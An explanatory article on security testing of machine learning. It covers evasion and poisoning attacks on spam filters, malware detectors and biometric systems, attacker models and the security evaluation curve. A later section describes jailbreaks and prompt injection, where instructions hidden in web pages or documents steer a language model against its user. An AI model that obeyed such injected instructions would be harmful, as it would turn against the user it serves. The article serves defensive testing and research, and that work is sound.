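# Security evaluation of machine learning as a form of software testing

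## Why accuracy on held-out data is not a security test

Security evaluation of machine learning tests whether a system that learned its behaviour from data will fail when somebody tries to make it fail. Such systems range from spam filters and image classifiers to language models that browse the web and run programs. The work borrows from software testing, which is used to find faults in programs, and from security engineering, which is used to work out what an attacker would do with those faults. Both fields developed around programs that people wrote line by line. Developers usually judge a learned program by its accuracy on held-out data, which reveals little about how it will perform against an attacker.

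### How developers grade a learned program

Machine learning is useful where a programmer cannot write the rule down. Nobody can list the conditions that make an email spam, though most people can look at one and tell. So the developer collects examples, each an input x with its right answer y (the label), and chooses a family of functions F with adjustable numbers in them, the parameters. Training is the search for the parameters that make the smallest errors on the examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write it as the choice of the function f* that minimises the total loss over a training set S:

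f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in S

The loss ℓ is zero for a right answer and typically positive for a wrong one. The function that training produces is the model. A model that outputs one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate", is a classifier.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new emails, since a lookup table that stored every example would score perfectly and be useless on the next email. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and measure the model's accuracy, the share of those examples it gets right. In k-fold cross-validation, a common refinement, they split the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

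Held-out accuracy predicts a model's performance in use by assuming that the inputs it will meet follow the same probability distribution as the developer's data. This assumption is called stationarity. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) points out that it helped people design effective algorithms but also left out anyone who might change the distribution on purpose.

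### A filter and a spammer

Distributions shift even without attackers. A model trained on pictures from one camera may do badly on pictures from another. In security the shift can be fast. According to a figure cited by Ceschin and colleagues (2024), 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Researchers call such change over time concept drift, and they partly address it by training on older data, testing on newer data, and retraining often. In a talk summarised in *Security of Machine Learning*, a seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, Fabio Pierazzi said that even the best Android malware detectors lose performance quickly when tested on data newer than their training data, and that cross-validation gives only an upper bound on their performance.

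Dalvi et al. (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that deploying a filter changes the data it will see. Spam filters worked well at first, but spammers then began to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. When filters changed to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. Learning methods built for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. No way of splitting old data can show how a new filter will perform once spammers adapt to it, because the data was collected before the filter existed.

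The mechanism is easy to see in a linear filter, a type that was common in the 2000s. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i occurs in an email and 0 if it does not. Training gives each word a weight wᵢ, positive for words that turn up mostly in spam and negative for words that turn up mostly in legitimate mail. The filter adds the weights of the words present to a constant,

g(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ

and blocks the email if g(x) is zero or more. A spammer who adds enough words with negative weights pulls the sum below zero, and the reader still sees the advertisement.

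Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer must add to an email to get it past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of that May. Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list, a spammer who couldn't test messages against the filter needed to add 150 words or fewer to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could send trial messages and see which got through needed 30.

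The same experiment shows that accuracy is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. At an equal rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Yet its most negative word provided about 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Spammers who could not test messages against the filter found naive Bayes somewhat easier to beat, because they had trouble finding the maximum entropy filter's heaviest words. Which filter is safer therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which accuracy does not measure.

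*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) compares eight spam filters that a designer might choose between, built from two learning algorithms and four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight performed very similarly on held-out mail, so accuracy alone gave the designer no reason to prefer any of them. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew every weight and could add or disguise words in each spam email, and they gradually raised the number of words the spammer could change. All the spam got through once that number reached between 30 and 50, depending on the filter. Before that point, the filters' performance declined at very different rates, and a logistic regression model with the largest vocabulary outperformed the rest throughout.

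The assumption that the attacker knows all the weights is harsh, and a real spammer would probably need more words. Stale data cannot explain these results, because both experiments used earlier mail for training and later mail for testing, which is the usual precaution against drift.

### The vocabulary of attack

The spammers in these experiments used evasion, which means altering a trained model's inputs while leaving the model itself alone. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Goodfellow and his co-authors made one for a road-sign classifier by adding a small, precisely computed pattern to a photograph of a stop sign. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier labels it a yield sign.

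Such a test needs a limit on what the attacker may do, because some changes to an input also change the right answer. If somebody paints a yield symbol over the stop sign, a model that reports a yield sign is correct. The perturbation budget is the largest change a test allows. In the spam experiment, it was the number of words changed per email. For images, it may be the number of pixels altered, or the most that any one pixel may change. The budget is a substitute for requiring that the right answer stay the same. In some fields, testers state that requirement directly. For example, altered malware counts only if it still runs and does its damage.

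In poisoning, the attacker alters the data from which the model learns. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) simulated a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sent emails filled with everyday vocabulary. The filter's owner correctly labeled these as spam and trained on them, so the filter began to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam and to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, most users would have had no reason to keep the filter on. The messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained six or seven times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so a defender who counted words might have noticed them. Frequent retraining is the standard remedy for evasion, and Lowd and Meek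 had found in preliminary tests that it weakened their attack, but every round of retraining on incoming mail gives a poisoner another chance.

Two numbers summarise most such tests. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal under the stated limits. It was 50% for Lowd and Meek's spammer, who had trial messages and a limit of 30 words. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attacker who tries all 950 turns 380 of them into errors. The ordinary accuracy is 95%, the attack success rate is 40% (380 of 950), and the robust accuracy is 57% (570 of 1,000). A report should state the denominator of the success rate, because the rate would change if it included the 50 images that the model got wrong without an attack.

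The gap between 95% and 57% arises because full robust accuracy is a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the fraction of randomly drawn inputs x for which f(x) = y. Full robust accuracy counts x as correct only if f(x′) = y for every x′ within the budget around x, so a single misclassified point nearby makes x count as an error. After training, the model's boundary between classes is slightly wrong almost everywhere. Randomly drawn inputs seldom fall in the narrow strip between this boundary and the true one, but an attacker searches for inputs that do. A test that runs one particular attack may also miss some misclassified points, so the robust accuracy it reports is an upper bound on the full robust accuracy.

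### The vocabulary of testing

Software testers have long looked for inputs that are rare and bad. Take a program that computes postage from the weight of a parcel.

- A test case is an input together with what should come out, say a parcel of 250 grams and the correct charge.
- The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Here it is a comparison with the published table of rates.
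- An adequacy criterion measures whether a set of tests is thorough enough, for instance by the share of the program's lines that the tests run.
- Fuzzing is automated testing that keeps mutating inputs (a negative weight, a weight with forty digits) and retains those that show new behaviour.
- Mutation testing plants known faults in the program, such as a "less than" turned into a "greater than", to see whether the tests catch them.

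*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "testing". Machine learning researchers use the word for estimating a model's predictive accuracy during development, while software testers use it for examining how a system behaves across a range of qualities, including robustness and reliability. A team that has only estimated its model's accuracy can therefore truthfully report that it has tested the model.

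Software testing's methods are harder to apply to machine learning than its terms, and the first difficulty is the oracle. The postage program's output can be checked against a table of rates. A spam filter has no equivalent, because it was trained to do a job for which nobody could write the rule. Testers use labels in place of a specification, and labels can be wrong. Lowd and Meek drew no conclusions from their filters' raw error rates because Hotmail's volunteers had mislabelled some messages, by accident or from malice, and disagreed about what spam is.

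The logic of a learned program is also inferred from data, as Marijan and Gotlieb stress, so a fault may lie in the training examples even when every line of code is correct. A programmer can fix a postage program that overcharges by correcting the faulty comparison, but a classifier that takes a stop sign for a yield sign has no such line to correct, because the error comes from a very large set of numbers that together put the boundary in the wrong place. Some systems also keep learning in service, or give different outputs for the same input on consecutive runs, so they may pass a test one day and fail it the next even though nobody has changed the code.

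### From a question to a discipline

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Two years later, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley asked a more general question in the title of their paper, "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" They classified the possible attacks and proposed some defences, which they described as speculative. By 2010, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had narrowed the question to evaluation, asking how to determine whether a learning system meets security requirements.

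In September 2012, researchers from computer security and machine learning spent a week on such problems at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The manifesto that followed, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), called the study of learning in adversarial environments "an emerging discipline". Dagstuhl's summary of the workshop records much unease about using learning in security applications at all, and a call for benchmarks to measure how secure an algorithm is.

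A second Dagstuhl seminar took up the subject in July 2022, after a decade of attacks on image classifiers had made it famous. Its organisers, Biggio and colleagues, wrote that no comprehensive theory or design methodology was yet known for the security of machine learning, and that most proposed defences were heuristics without formal guarantees. Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor told the meeting that many defences had looked strong only because the attacks used to test them had failed for reasons unrelated to the defences. They said that guidelines for better evaluation existed, but that the automatic testing and debugging tools needed to apply them systematically did not. Kathrin Grosse presented evidence from industry, based on 15 interviews and a survey of 139 people, that evasion and poisoning both happen in practice, though neither yet seemed frequent.

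In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' reference taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Modern cryptography, they write, often relies on algorithms with a formal proof of security under certain conditions. The widely used learning algorithms still have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt most protections because they appear to work in practice. Whether a protection works depends first on whom it is meant to stop, so a tester has to write down an attacker model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

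## What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The attacker model serves as the specification of a security test, and calling a malware detector "robust" means nothing without one. A tester can check, for example, the claim that an attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts, and who can add up to ten kilobytes to a malicious file, gets at most 5% of such files past it. That claim can hold even if the same detector fails against an attacker who can read its parameters.

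### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by their influence, security violation and specificity, and later schemes build on this taxonomy. Biggio and colleagues summarise it in their 2014 paper on pattern classifiers.

Influence describes where the attacker interferes. A causative attack, such as poisoning, undermines the learning process. An exploratory attack exploits the trained classifier without interfering with learning. Evasion and querying a model to find out about its training data are both exploratory.

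The security violation is the harm the attack does. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets past the classifier, for example by passing off a malicious file as legitimate. In an availability violation, the attack shuts out legitimate users, for example by making a filter block their mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains confidential information.

Attacks range in specificity from targeted, which concern one or a few particular samples, to indiscriminate. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, credit Barreno and colleagues with distinguishing the spammer who needs one particular message to get through from one who will settle for any. The good-word attacks on Hotmail's spam filters were indiscriminate exploratory integrity attacks, and the flood of everyday vocabulary sent to SpamBayes was an indiscriminate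 causative availability attack.

A phrase such as "targeted integrity attack" is too ambiguous to test against, because papers use both labels in different ways. Gilmer and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it has to produce one specific wrong answer, such as a cat labelled as a dog, which is different from aiming at one specific sample. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) defines an integrity attack as one that aims for false positives. For a malware detector, where "positive" means malicious, that is the reverse of what Biggio and colleagues mean.

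### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues wanted to describe an attacker precisely enough to simulate one. They assume that the attacker acts rationally, so once a tester has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, the best attack strategy follows.

They write the goal as an objective function, a quantity that the attacker tries to make as large or as small as possible. For an indiscriminate integrity attack on a malware detector f, with malicious files x₁ to xₙ, it could be

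maximise (1/n) Σ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = legitimate], over every alteration a that the attacker is able to make

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. For a targeted privacy attack, the goal might be to recover one enrolled user's fingerprint from the yes-or-no answers of a biometric lock, with as few queries as possible. The function lets a tester rank two attacks. "Evade the detector" does not: it leaves open whether getting 90% of files through with a thousand queries is better than getting 40% through with ten.

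Knowledge has five parts, and the attacker may have any of them wholly, partly or not at all:

- the training data
- the features, meaning the measured properties of an input that the classifier works from
- the learning algorithm and the form of the decision function, for instance that it is linear
- the parameters that training produced
- the feedback available, such as the labels the classifier gives to inputs the attacker submits

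The description of the attacker's capability has four parts. The tester states whether the attack is causative or exploratory, whether it changes the class priors (the proportions of malicious and legitimate samples), how many samples of each class the attacker controls in training and in use, and which features the attacker can alter and how far. The limits on altering features depend on the application, because some features only change together and altered malware still has to work. Similarly, *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) accepts attacks computed on features only if the attacker can build a real file that has the altered features.

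### Two attackers of one malware detector

Suppose a company sells an antivirus product that classifies programs by features such as the system functions they call. The company retrains the classifier every week, partly on samples from a public sharing service. The attackers are a ransomware writer and a saboteur who wants the product to block a competitor's accounting program.

| | Ransomware author | Saboteur |
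|---|---|---|
| Goal | As many of the author's own files as possible labelled legitimate (integrity, indiscriminate) | One accounting program labelled malicious (availability, targeted) |
| Training data | Unknown | Knows that the sharing service supplies part of it |
| Features | Guesses from published research | Guesses from published research |
| Learning algorithm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parameters | Unknown | Unknown |
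| Feedback | Verdicts on any file, from a purchased copy | Verdict on the accounting program after each retraining |
| Influence | Exploratory | Causative |
| Class priors | Unchanged | Slightly more malicious samples in training |
| Samples controlled | The author's own malicious files in use, none in training | Some malicious training samples, none in use |
| Features altered | Any, if the ransomware still runs | Any, if the company still labels the uploads malicious |

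The two attackers require very different tests of the same detector. To simulate the ransomware author, the tester alters working malware and counts the files the detector misses. To simulate the saboteur, the tester adds doctored samples to the training data, retrains the detector, and checks how it classifies a single program. A detector that does very well on the ransomware test may fail the sabotage test the first time it is retrained.

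Attackers can sabotage a deployed model through the data it learns from. Vassilev and colleagues report that someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, to misclassify that family. They also report that attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter. They write that such attacks are hard to mount, and the systems attacked in their examples kept learning from newly received data.

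The least reliable entry in the table is "unknown" in the row on parameters. If the detector runs on the customer's computer, its parameters are there too, and the entry is correct only if nobody reverse-engineers the product.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace a captured system. Security engineers have since applied the principle well beyond ciphers, and they call reliance on a hidden design "security by obscurity". Biggio and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers, arguing that a designer should assume as little as possible about what will stay secret.

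For learned models, the principle supports white-box tests, because attackers can discover much of what a developer hopes to hide. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to learn about its structure and parameters. The attacker cannot extract an exact copy, but can build a substitute that performs similarly and study that. Attacks developed on one model often succeed on another. Many developers also start from a model that others may have too. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that 48.1% took a third party's model and trained it further on their own data.

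White-box tests also cover attackers who know less. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one by ignoring some of what they know. If the best possible white-box attack fails, every attack with less knowledge and the same goal and capabilities fails too. We can't conclude anything about better-informed attackers from a failed black-box attack. (In practice, a tester runs the best attack available, which may be much weaker than the best possible one.) White-box access also saves time, because the tester can compute gradients, which show how small changes to each part of an input would affect the model's error. The tester can then find weaknesses in days that an outsider might take months to find.

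The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because white-box tests are in one respect harsher than the tests ciphers have to pass. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender keeps one secret, the key, which is short, random and easy to replace. A fully informed attacker of a classifier knows even its parameters, so the defender has no secret left. Retraining is a poor substitute for changing a key, because it is slow and the new model may share the old one's weaknesses.

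Researchers also disagree about what the attacker knows in a white-box test. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. The white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper calls nearly the same partial knowledge "gray-box". In a single sentence, one paper gives its black-box attacker both "no access to the target model" and access through its public interface. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop the colour terms and have testers state whether the attacker's knowledge of each component of the system is perfect, limited or zero.

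### Do real attackers work this way?

Critics call the field's attacker models unrealistic, but the two best-known critiques give opposite reasons. Gilmer and colleagues think researchers restrict the attacker too much, while Apruzzese and colleagues think researchers assume the attacker has too much knowledge and patience.

Gilmer and colleagues looked at papers that propose defences for image classifiers. In well over fifty of them the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may change it only slightly, by a distance of at most ε. The critics compared this rule with what attackers might want to do, and sorted the freedom an attacker has over an input into five levels:

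| Freedom of the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change to a given input | No convincing example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards look on |
| Any input that carries a given payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
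| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate can crop the boxing match or film it from a television screen, because the viewers want the stream and don't mind. A malware author has no reason to start from a randomly chosen file or to keep the changes small. Papers often justify studying tiny changes by describing an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and the cars have to be designed to cope with missing signs anyway. The usual mathematical measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel looks like a subtle change but is a large one by these measures. A defence against changes up to size ε may therefore give no protection against an attacker with a practical aim.

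Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company for the web pages that its phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The detector is a set of image classifiers that looks for imitations of well-known brands. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them before they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. In 25 of those, the phishers had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred the logo, and in 20 they had cropped it. These methods take little effort and don't require a gradient, and phishers have used them for decades.

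The sample included only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell from a page alone how its maker arrived at it. In a February 2023 talk on the paper, they rephrased its title as a question, whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

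Their account of Facebook's defences against spam is harder to discount. A spammer has to get past three layers, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and abnormal activity, before a classifier assesses the content of the post. The first layer blocks attackers who send rapid queries. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Most black-box attacks in the literature, however, assume a single model that answers every query immediately.

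Conversely, an attacker can succeed even when the model classifies its input correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that shrinks images before classification. The classifier correctly labelled the shrunken image, but that image no longer matched the one submitted. In another case, researchers projected human figures onto a road and real cars stopped for them, as their makers intended them to do for people. An attacker model limited to the classifier would exclude both attacks.

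Apruzzese and colleagues want every attacker model to include the costs to both sides, including human effort, which the usual measure, the number of queries, leaves out. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, and ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. The winning team used 320 queries, but it had two people and finished on day 42. Third place went to one person who used 608 queries and finished on day 12. They also quote a discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument. He said that attackers spend little on computing an adversarial example and much more on building a tool that produces varied attacks with no tell-tale marks.

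Other work supports them on access. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of practitioners said that outsiders could both query their model and see its internals, as white-box evasion requires. Black-box evasion was feasible against 34.6%. Published black-box attacks mostly need 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed that number; companies tended to allow none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with published success rates above 95% do worse against real cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure success. For systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see the model nor query it, so defences against gradient attacks have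 large drawbacks and little benefit.

The survey, however, counted only the access that companies grant, which leaves out theft, insiders and substitute models. Attacks on deployed systems also happen. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as companies that had faced them within three years. And gradients may only speed up the search for inputs that an attacker could find without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as one who runs the same search but picks the changes at random and keeps the best. If gradients only speed up the search, cruder attackers could also exploit the weaknesses that a white-box test finds, but they would need more trials.

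Apruzzese and colleagues themselves accept that it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to deal first with common threats. This seems the right division, because the two groups are testing different claims. Somebody who publishes a defence claims that it works, and one informed attacker is enough to refute that. A company deciding how to spend its money needs to know which attacks are likely and what they would cost it. One evaluation can serve both groups. FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, was tested first against attackers who did not know it existed, and then against attackers with progressively more knowledge and capability.

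Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of the small-change rule still applies when the attacker knows more, because knowledge doesn't make up for an unrealistic limit on what the attacker may alter. A white-box test that allows only tiny changes still leaves out the person with the bag.

### Attackers who can type anything

For classifiers and other predictive systems, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is close to the older schemes. In it, Vassilev and colleagues keep integrity, availability and privacy as the attacker's possible objectives, and grade the attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. They list six capabilities, four of which are control over the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code. The other two are the ability to send queries and a limit on whether the attacker can choose the labels of poisoned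 samples.

For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. One example is a jailbreak, an input that a user writes to get a language model to produce what its developer forbids. The taxonomy also adds a capability, control over resources such as the web pages and documents that a model reads while it works. An attacker with this control can attempt prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in those resources to make the model act against its user's intent.

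These additions change who the attacker is. A jailbreaker is an ordinary user who is authorized to query the model, and the developer is trying to protect other people from what the model would produce. In prompt injection through a web page, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never interact with the model directly. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four attacker objectives, since injected instructions might stall a system, distort its answers, leak a user's data or make it produce forbidden output. "Secure against prompt injection" is therefore too vague to serve as a specification, as "robust" was.

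The larger change is in what the attacker can do. A jailbreaker can use any input at all, with no need to start from a given one or stay close to it. This is the bottom row in the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues. Prompt injection is sometimes mildly constrained, for instance when a person reading the same page should notice nothing odd, but often no person reads what the model reads.

Robust accuracy requires the right label y on every x′ within a perturbation budget around x, so it is undefined without a budget. If x′ can be any text, x no longer matters, and y may not be the right answer to x′. The tester can then only ask whether any input makes the model produce forbidden output. Testing can show that such an input exists by finding one successful jailbreak, but it can't prove that none exists, however many attempts fail. This criterion is also useless for comparing models, because a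 model that produces forbidden output once in a million attempts fails the test just as one that does so every time.

The budget also made tests easier to score and compare. Because changes within the budget didn't alter the right answer, a program could score a test by comparing labels, whereas somebody now has to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. Two laboratories that allow the same maximum change per pixel can also compare their results, even if they used different attacks.

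Testers can restore a limit by restricting the attacker's effort, such as the number of attempts, the hours of work or the money spent. That brings jailbreak tests close to the cost-based attacker models that Apruzzese and colleagues asked for. But different measures of effort can rank attacks differently. In their phishing competition, the attack with the fewest queries took the most human time. And unlike a limit of one unit of change per pixel, a limit such as "one skilled person working for a week" describes a stronger attacker each time that person's tools improve.

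## Turning an attacker model into a test

An attacker model becomes a test when someone carries out the attack it describes and measures how the classifier performs. Doing this before deployment is a form of what-if analysis, in which the designer simulates a hypothetical attack and works out its consequences instead of learning about them from a real one.

### Reacting and anticipating

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) describes how spammers and filter makers responded to each other over image spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached pictures, where text filters could not find them, and by 2006 and 2007 they were sending large amounts of image spam. Filter makers responded by blocking known pictures and using character-recognition software to extract the text from suspicious ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with noise, like the noise in the puzzles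 websites use to keep out spam bots. Filter makers next trained classifiers on the visual features of the images. Image spam has declined since, but spammers have kept inventing other tricks.

In a reactive arms race, the designer studies each new attack after it has worked. Biggio and colleagues recommend that the designer instead model an attacker in advance, simulate the attack, measure its effect, and develop a countermeasure if the effect is large enough to matter. They expect this to slow the arms race but not end it, because attackers will need more time, skill and money to find a weakness that the designer has missed.

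What-if analysis covers only the attacks that somebody thinks to simulate. For example, a designer who tested a text filter in 2004 against every possible change of words would not have learned how it handled messages inside images.

### The four steps

The procedure that Biggio and colleagues published in 2014 starts with an attack scenario. The tester states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derives an attack strategy from them. The strategy has to specify quantitatively how the attack changes the proportions of legitimate and malicious samples, what fraction of each class the attacker manipulates, and how the manipulation changes the features.

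The second step is a model of the data under attack. Let Y be the class of a sample (legitimate or malicious), X its features, and A a yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker has manipulated it. Then

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) · p(A | Y) · p(X | Y, A)

Each factor expresses one part of the attacker's strategy. The factor p(Y) is the proportion of each class, p(A | Y) is the fraction of that class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X | Y, A) describes what manipulated and untouched samples look like. The tester writes one such model for the training data and another for the test data. Evasion changes only the test data, while poisoning changes the training data. Untouched samples have the same distribution as the data the designer collected, so the stationarity assumption still holds for them.

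In the third step, the tester builds training and test sets that follow these models. Manipulated samples can seldom be described by a formula, so the tester simulates the attack to produce a collection of them, kept separate from the untouched samples. The tester draws a class at random according to p(Y), decides at random according to p(A | Y) whether the sample will be manipulated, and then picks a sample, with replacement, from the matching collection. The tester repeats this until the set is large enough. If 60% of emails are spam and the attacker manipulates half of the spam, a test set of 1,000 emails will contain about 400 legitimate emails, 300 untouched spam emails and 300 manipulated ones. In some poisoning attacks, the attacker chooses each new sample based on those already in the training data, so the tester adds the manipulated samples last, one at a time.

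In the fourth step, the tester measures the classifier's performance in the usual way, by training it on the training set and running it on the test set. If cross-validation produced several pairs of sets, the tester averages the results.

The procedure works with any method of producing manipulated samples, so testers can use it with attacks that earlier researchers devised for individual applications. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that its results depend on the data and that it gives only general guidance on simulating attacks. Someone who understands malware or fingerprints still has to make the manipulated samples.

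### A filter with five words

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a linear filter, which blocks an email if its score is zero or more. Suppose the constant w₀ is −0.5 and the filter knows five words:

| Word | prize | free | click | meeting | thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The spammer knows these weights and may change up to n words in each email, either by inserting a word or by disguising one so that the filter no longer recognises it. Each change moves the score by the size of that word's weight, whatever the other words are, so the best strategy is greedy. The spammer goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, disguising positive words that are present and inserting negative words that are absent, and stops after n changes.

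An email that contains "prize", "free" and "click" starts at −0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 4.2. With one change, the spammer disguises "prize" and the score falls to 2.2. With two, the spammer also inserts "meeting" and the score is 0.6, so the filter still blocks the email. It takes a third change, disguising "free", to bring the score to −0.9 and get the email through. Here is the same calculation for a test set of four spam emails:

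| Words in the email | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, free, click | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| prize, free | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| free, click | 2.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| prize | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| **Share blocked** | **100%** | **75%** | **25%** | **0%** |

If we plot the bottom row against n, the line starts at 100%, drops a little with the first change and steeply with the second, and reaches zero at the third. Biggio and Roli call such a plot a security evaluation curve. Its horizontal axis is the strength of the attack, such as the number of changed words or poisoned training samples, and its vertical axis is the classifier's performance. Ordinary evaluation on held-out data gives only the leftmost point. A classifier that outperforms another at that point may do worse under stronger attacks.

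How fast a linear filter's curve falls depends partly on how evenly training spreads the weights. Before 2010, researchers were trying to train filters with more even weights so that spammers would have to change more words.

A whole curve is also harder to misread than a test at one perturbation budget. Biggio and Roli report an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had learned to recognise 28 objects. One version of the system rejected any image that was too far from its training examples. This defence worked against small alterations, though it caused some extra errors on unaltered images. It failed against larger alterations because the features its neural network computed from the altered image became indistinguishable from those of the wrong object, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object. A tester who tried only small alterations would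 have concluded that the defence worked.

The greedy strategy is optimal only because the filter is linear. In most modern classifiers, the effect of one change depends on the others, so the tester needs a search tuned to the classifier. If the search is poor, the curve will make the classifier look more secure than it is.

### Spam, fingerprints and network traffic

Biggio and colleagues tried their procedure on three applications. The first was the comparison of eight spam filters described earlier. They trained each filter on 10,000 emails and tested it on the next 10,000, manipulating all the spam in the test set but none of the legitimate mail. They measured performance only at settings where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail, because losing real mail is much worse for users than seeing some spam. Since the eight curves started at almost the same height, the designer could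 choose the one that fell most slowly without losing accuracy.

The second application was a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face. Many people believed such a system was harder to fool than one with a single check, because an impostor would have to fake both traits. The system computes a matching score for how closely each trait resembles the enrolled user's. It then estimates how many times more likely the genuine user is to produce this pair of scores than an impostor is, and accepts the person if that ratio is high enough.

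Using scores from 517 people, the researchers simulated a perfect fake by replacing one of an impostor's two scores with the genuine user's score. At the setting they examined, the system accepts 90% of genuine attempts and 0.1% of impostors. Impostors got in 10% of the time with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of the time with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The likely reason is that the system had learned from impostors who faked nothing and rarely had very high fingerprint scores, so it treated one such score as strong evidence of a genuine user. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but the result still refutes the argument that an impostor must fake both traits.

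In the third application, the more accurate classifier was less secure. The system monitors traffic to a web server and raises an alarm at anything unusual. It learns what is usual from recent unlabeled traffic, and its operators retrain it periodically. An attacker can therefore send harmless packets that resemble a planned intrusion, so that the system learns to classify the intrusion as normal. The system represents a packet only by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it, so the attacker can shuffle the bytes of an intrusive packet to make it harmless without changing its representation.

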